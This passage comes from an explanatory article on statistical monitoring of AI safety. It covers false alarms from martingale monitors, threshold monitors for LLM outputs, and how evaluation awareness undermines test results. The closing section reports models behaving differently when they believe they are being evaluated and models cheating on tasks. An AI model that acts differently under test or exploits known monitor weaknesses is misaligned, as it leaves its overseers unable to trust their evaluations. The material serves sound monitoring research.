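A comparison between versions can't detect a problem that affects both equally. If users discover a jailbreak that works equally well on the old and new models, failures rise in both groups and the test raises no alarm. To catch that, the developer still has to monitor the failure rate itself, with a detector that depends on knowing the normal rate.

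## Alarms on real data streams when the assumptions fail

A monitor does not need to know the normal failure rate if it compares each new result with earlier results from the same stream. This assumes the results are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested such a monitor on real data. The monitor's alarms triggered corrections to forecasting models, so a false alarm could lead to a harmful correction.

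### A monitor that ranks each new error

The experiment used three forecasting models with fixed weights (TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5), each of which predicts the next 96 values of a series. A Kalman filter, an algorithm that revises its estimates after every observation, uses recent errors to correct the forecasts. At each step it also computes a score by summing the 96 squared errors, each divided by the size the filter expects.

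The monitor, a conformal test martingale, turns these scores into bets:

1. It ranks the new score against the previous 250. A score in the top 1% gets a p-value of about 0.01.
2. Nineteen bettors each multiply their money by ε × p^(ε−1), the same conversion DISCO uses, with ε running from 0.05 to 0.95.
3. When the bettors' average balance reaches $20, the monitor raises an alarm and resets the balance to $1.

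If the scores are exchangeable, a new score is equally likely to take any rank, so the bets are fair. In the textbook version, Ville's inequality then caps the chance of ever reaching $20 at 5%. Han and Qu's version uses a sliding window, so it has no proven bound, and they checked it by simulation.

The order of the scores strongly affects the balance. Two p-values of 0.01 in a row raise it from $1 to about $27. With exchangeable scores, any given pair of steps has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing two p-values that low, but such pairs are common if high scores come in runs.

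The system treats an alarm as a sign that the data have drifted. It then makes the filter learn faster for 50 steps and partly resets the filter's uncertainty estimate. A separate rule limits the influence of isolated outliers.

### Alarms in all 135 runs

Han and Qu used five public datasets: two on electricity transformers, and one each on weather, electricity use and road traffic. They compared three versions of the monitored system. One had the full response to alarms, one had only the outlier rule, and one replaced the Kalman filter with a simpler learner. They ran each version on every dataset with three forecasting models and three random seeds, for 45 runs per version. They fixed the settings and the criteria for success before the runs.

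| What the monitor received | Runs with at least one alarm |
|---|---|
| Scores from real data with no injected errors | 135 of 135 |
| Independent synthetic scores | 1 of 60 |
| Independent synthetic scores with extreme values | 0 of 60 |
| Scores from the full system on synthetic data without drift | 60 of 60 |

A 5% bound would allow about 7 of the 135 runs to raise an alarm, but each run raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms. The second and third rows show that the monitor's construction did not cause the excess alarms, although one alarm in 60 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 8%.

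The 135 runs all replay the same five series, so they are not independent evidence. Real data may also have drifted, and Han and Qu don't claim otherwise, so an alarm can be a correct rejection of exchangeability. But the system treats it as a reason to change the filter, which is a much stronger conclusion.

The last row of the table shows that drift in the data is not the only cause of alarms. The synthetic series followed a fixed pattern plus independent noise, but the filter was learning as it produced the scores, which made them non-exchangeable. Every run raised 33 to 42 alarms, the first within 67 steps.

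### How the alarms made the forecasts worse

The weather series has a brief episode of large errors around step 18,536. During the errors that preceded it, the monitor raised an alarm every five to ten steps, so the faster learning never had time to wear off. At the worst step, TimesFM's squared error was 12 times what it was with the same filter and no monitor. Its average error over the whole series rose from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1. With the other two forecasting models, errors grew so large that a safety limit stopped all six runs.

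Most of this damage came from resetting the filter's uncertainty. In later experiments, with and without injected errors, 60 of 450 runs stopped under the full response, but only one of 450 stopped without the reset. The failures also depended on an unrealistic test condition, in which the filter received all 96 true values immediately, although most lay in the future. When the values arrived 96 steps late, no clean run on the weather data failed, but the monitored filter still had larger final errors than the unmonitored one with all three forecasting models.

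The monitor didn't help when drift did occur either. On synthetic data with known shifts, the filter took longer to recover with the monitor than without it for every seed. The outlier rule was the useful part. When Han and Qu corrupted 5% of the labels in one transformer dataset with isolated spikes, the filter's error rose by 332% without monitoring and by 15% with the outlier rule.

Changing the detector did not stop the alarms. Han and Qu replayed the recorded p-values through CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts e-detectors with thresholds of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and both detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold. At 10,000, the Shiryaev–Roberts detector raised a median of 320 alarms per run, whereas exchangeable data would have produced between one and five. Both detectors worked as intended on independent synthetic data.

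### Overlapping labels and a filter that is still learning

In an October follow-up, *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the alarms in the synthetic runs without drift to the filter's estimate of how noisy the data are. As this estimate settled, the average score climbed from about 90 to 96, so each new score tended to outrank most of the previous 250. The eleven variants that learned the noise level during the run each raised alarms in all 60 runs, while the eight that held it fixed each did so in one to three. A longer warm-up before monitoring eliminated the alarms.

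On real data, however, alarms still occurred in all 45 runs with the noise level held fixed. The researchers found a second problem in the labels, the true values used to score each forecast. Each forecast covers 96 steps and the next one starts a step later, so consecutive labels share 95 of their 96 values. One large error therefore affects 96 scores in a row.

Their Proposition 1 shows that this overlap breaks exchangeability even if nothing else is wrong. Let η₁, η₂, … be independent errors with the same distribution and variance σ², and let each score add m consecutive squared errors:

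sᵢ = (ηᵢ² + ηᵢ₊₁² + … + ηᵢ₊ₘ₋₁²) / σ².

For m of at least 2, these scores are not exchangeable. If the errors have a finite fourth moment, the correlation between scores k steps apart is (m − k)/m when k is below m, and zero when k is m or more. With m = 2, the first and second scores have a correlation of 1/2 because they share one error, while the first and third share none and have a correlation of zero. Shuffling the scores would make these two correlations equal. With m = 96, neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.99.

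To measure the effect, Han and colleagues changed only the labels, which either shared values or had fresh noise each time. They also ran the textbook monitor, which keeps all earlier scores and never resets, with three sets of random tie-breaks.

| Filter | Labels | Alarms, original monitor | Alarms, textbook monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the truth | Fresh | 0 of 60 | 2 to 3 of 60 |
| Fixed at the truth | Overlapping | 60 of 60 | 58 to 59 of 60 |
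| Learning | Fresh | 1 of 60 | 1 to 2 of 60 |
| Learning | Overlapping | 60 of 60 | 54 to 55 of 60 |

Scoring only every 96th forecast removes the overlap. This restores the guarantee when the filter is fixed at the truth, but no theorem covers a filter that learns. On the real series, sending the monitor only every 96th score cut the clean runs with an alarm from all 45 to 10 or 11, still well above the two or so that a 5% bound allows. Real errors are also related over time for reasons other than overlap. The forecasting models' own errors, with no filter involved, set off the textbook monitor in all 45 runs, or in 39 when the researchers kept rescaling them to recent errors.

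Adaptation can also hide a real change. The filter adapted to a lasting shift within 96 steps, and its errors then looked normal, while the fixed model's errors stayed high. In one test, an e-detector monitoring the fixed model's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs with an injected shift, and in none of the 45 matching runs without it. The same detector raised no alarm on the adapting filter's errors. An AI developer who keeps retraining a safety filter on flagged conversations could also keep a fixed copy and monitor its errors.

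### Corrections across streams need valid evidence within them

E-BH works under any dependence between metrics, but only if each metric's balance is a valid e-value. On the real series, the textbook monitor's balance had a median peak of more than $10²⁰. That is far above the $400 that e-BH requires to declare a single failure among twenty metrics, and even the $20 million it would require among a million. If twenty healthy metrics had balances like this, the developer would almost certainly declare a failure, and the FDR would be close to 1 instead of 0.05.

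A few bad streams can also lower the threshold for the others. If two metrics have huge, meaningless balances, e-BH counts them as two declarations, so a third metric needs only $133 instead of $400. Dividing α by the harmonic factor doesn't solve this, because it corrects for dependence between metrics but still requires each metric's p-value to be valid.

Safety dashboards can easily have the same overlap. If a developer updates a 24-hour failure rate every hour and feeds it to a monitor, consecutive values share 23 hours of data. Feeding in only each hour's new results removes the overlap, but daily or weekly patterns in traffic can still make the order of the results matter. The electricity scores in the October study, for instance, had a weekly cycle.

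Han and Qu recommend reporting the number of alarms on clean data, together with a null-calibration control, which runs the deployed system for its full length on data where nothing has changed. For a safety monitor, this could mean having an unchanged model answer randomly drawn prompts, with the graders and retraining already in use. Shuffling the finished scores is not enough, because it would destroy any order the system created. When Han and colleagues shuffled the data before feeding it to the system, the full system still raised alarms in all 60 runs.

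Ordinary tests for dependence can't replace this control. In one variant, a standard test detected dependence in 58 of 60 runs, but the monitor raised an alarm in only two. Counting alarms is more informative, although 60 clean runs without an alarm would barely support a false alarm rate below 5%.

### A simple threshold for language-model outputs

A monitor for individual conversations can tolerate dependence between turns if its guarantee treats each conversation as one unit. In July 2026, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues studied such a monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. A second model, the verifier, scores the output for safety after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm at the first score below a fixed threshold.

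The developer sets the threshold using labelled conversations. With 99 safe conversations and a false alarm limit of 5%, the method picks the highest threshold that flags at most four of them. A conversation counts as flagged if the alarm goes off at any step, so the limit already accounts for checking after every step. The limit holds on average if the labelled conversations are exchangeable with those being monitored. A stricter version keeps the false alarm rate within the limit for all but a chosen share of possible sets of labelled conversations.

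Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions with E-valuator, a sequential test that Sadhuka and colleagues introduced in 2025. At each step, E-valuator uses the whole history of scores, not only the latest one, to estimate how much more probable that history is for a failed output than for a successful one. The first version of E-valuator raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α, which would be valid if the ratio were exact. The second sets its alarm level from the highest ratios seen in successful outputs.

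| Task | Failure to detect | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems solved by Claude Haiku 4.5 or Mistral 7B | Wrong final answer | A model trained to check steps in maths |
| Conversations with human red-teamers | Successful attack | Llama Guard, a general safety classifier |
| Single replies in the FineHarm dataset | Harmful reply | A small classifier trained for this task |

False alarm rates stayed within their limits in nearly every case. The exception was that the first version of E-valuator exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's maths answers. A likely reason is that it had to estimate the likelihood ratio from data, and Mistral solves only 26% of the problems, which leaves few successful answers to learn from.

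Detection depended more on the verifier than on the statistical method. On FineHarm, the monitors caught almost all the harmful replies, but on the red-team conversations they caught fewer than 80% of the successful attacks. When the false alarm limit was about 30%, the monitors caught more than 90% of the errors in Mistral's answers using the maths checker, but only about half using Mistral's own token probabilities.

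The second version of E-valuator caught the most attacks in the red-team conversations, while the thresholds did best on FineHarm. The thresholds raised their correct alarms earlier. On the maths problems, these alarms typically came about halfway through an answer, which leaves time to stop it.

Unlike E-valuator, the threshold method can limit missed failures instead of false alarms. But a 10% limit requires at least nine labelled failures, and a developer may not have that many for a rare harm. Reducing missed failures also raises the number of false alarms.

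A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate can have an FDR far above 5%. Suppose 1% of 100,000 conversations are unsafe and the monitor catches 80% of them. It raises 800 correct alarms and 4,950 false ones, so 86% of its alarms are false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second check, but not if the developer counts each alarm as a confirmed failure.

### Models that behave differently under test

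Calibration relies on the assumption that labelled examples resemble real use. Release tests rely on a similar assumption, which can fail if a model recognises a test. In a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

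Considering that it might be in a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic looked for signs of such a change in its audit. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card includes little or nothing about how large the effect is or whether it makes the model look safer.

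Models can behave better or worse when they are being evaluated. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the environment measures agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%, though this result is tentative and comes from one task. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong objective shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

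The error bounds still hold for behaviour under test, but which of them carry over to real use depends on whether the model behaves better or worse in tests. If it behaves better, a metric that fails in tests also fails in use, so the bound on false declarations carries over, but the bound on wrong clearances does not. A proportional fall as large as Fable 5.2's would turn a 5% failure rate in use into about 1% in tests, and the SPRT in the running example would then clear the metric about 95% of the time. Testing more prompts would make this error more likely. If a model behaves worse in tests, as in Hsu and Arnesen's study, clearances carry over but declared failures may not.

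Comparisons between versions can mislead too. Fable 5.2 cheated less often than its predecessor, by 23 percentage points without the added line and by 46 points with it.

A developer could allow for the gap by testing against a stricter limit. If tests understate failures by at most a factor of five, ruling out a 3% rate in use means ruling out 0.6% in tests. For one metric with a preset number of prompts and a 10% error limit, that takes 383 passes in a row instead of 76. The developer needs evidence about real use to set the factor of five, because it can't be worked out from test results alone. Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations partly to reduce this gap. Canary tests and audits of production traffic measure behaviour in use, so they don't require extrapolating from tests.
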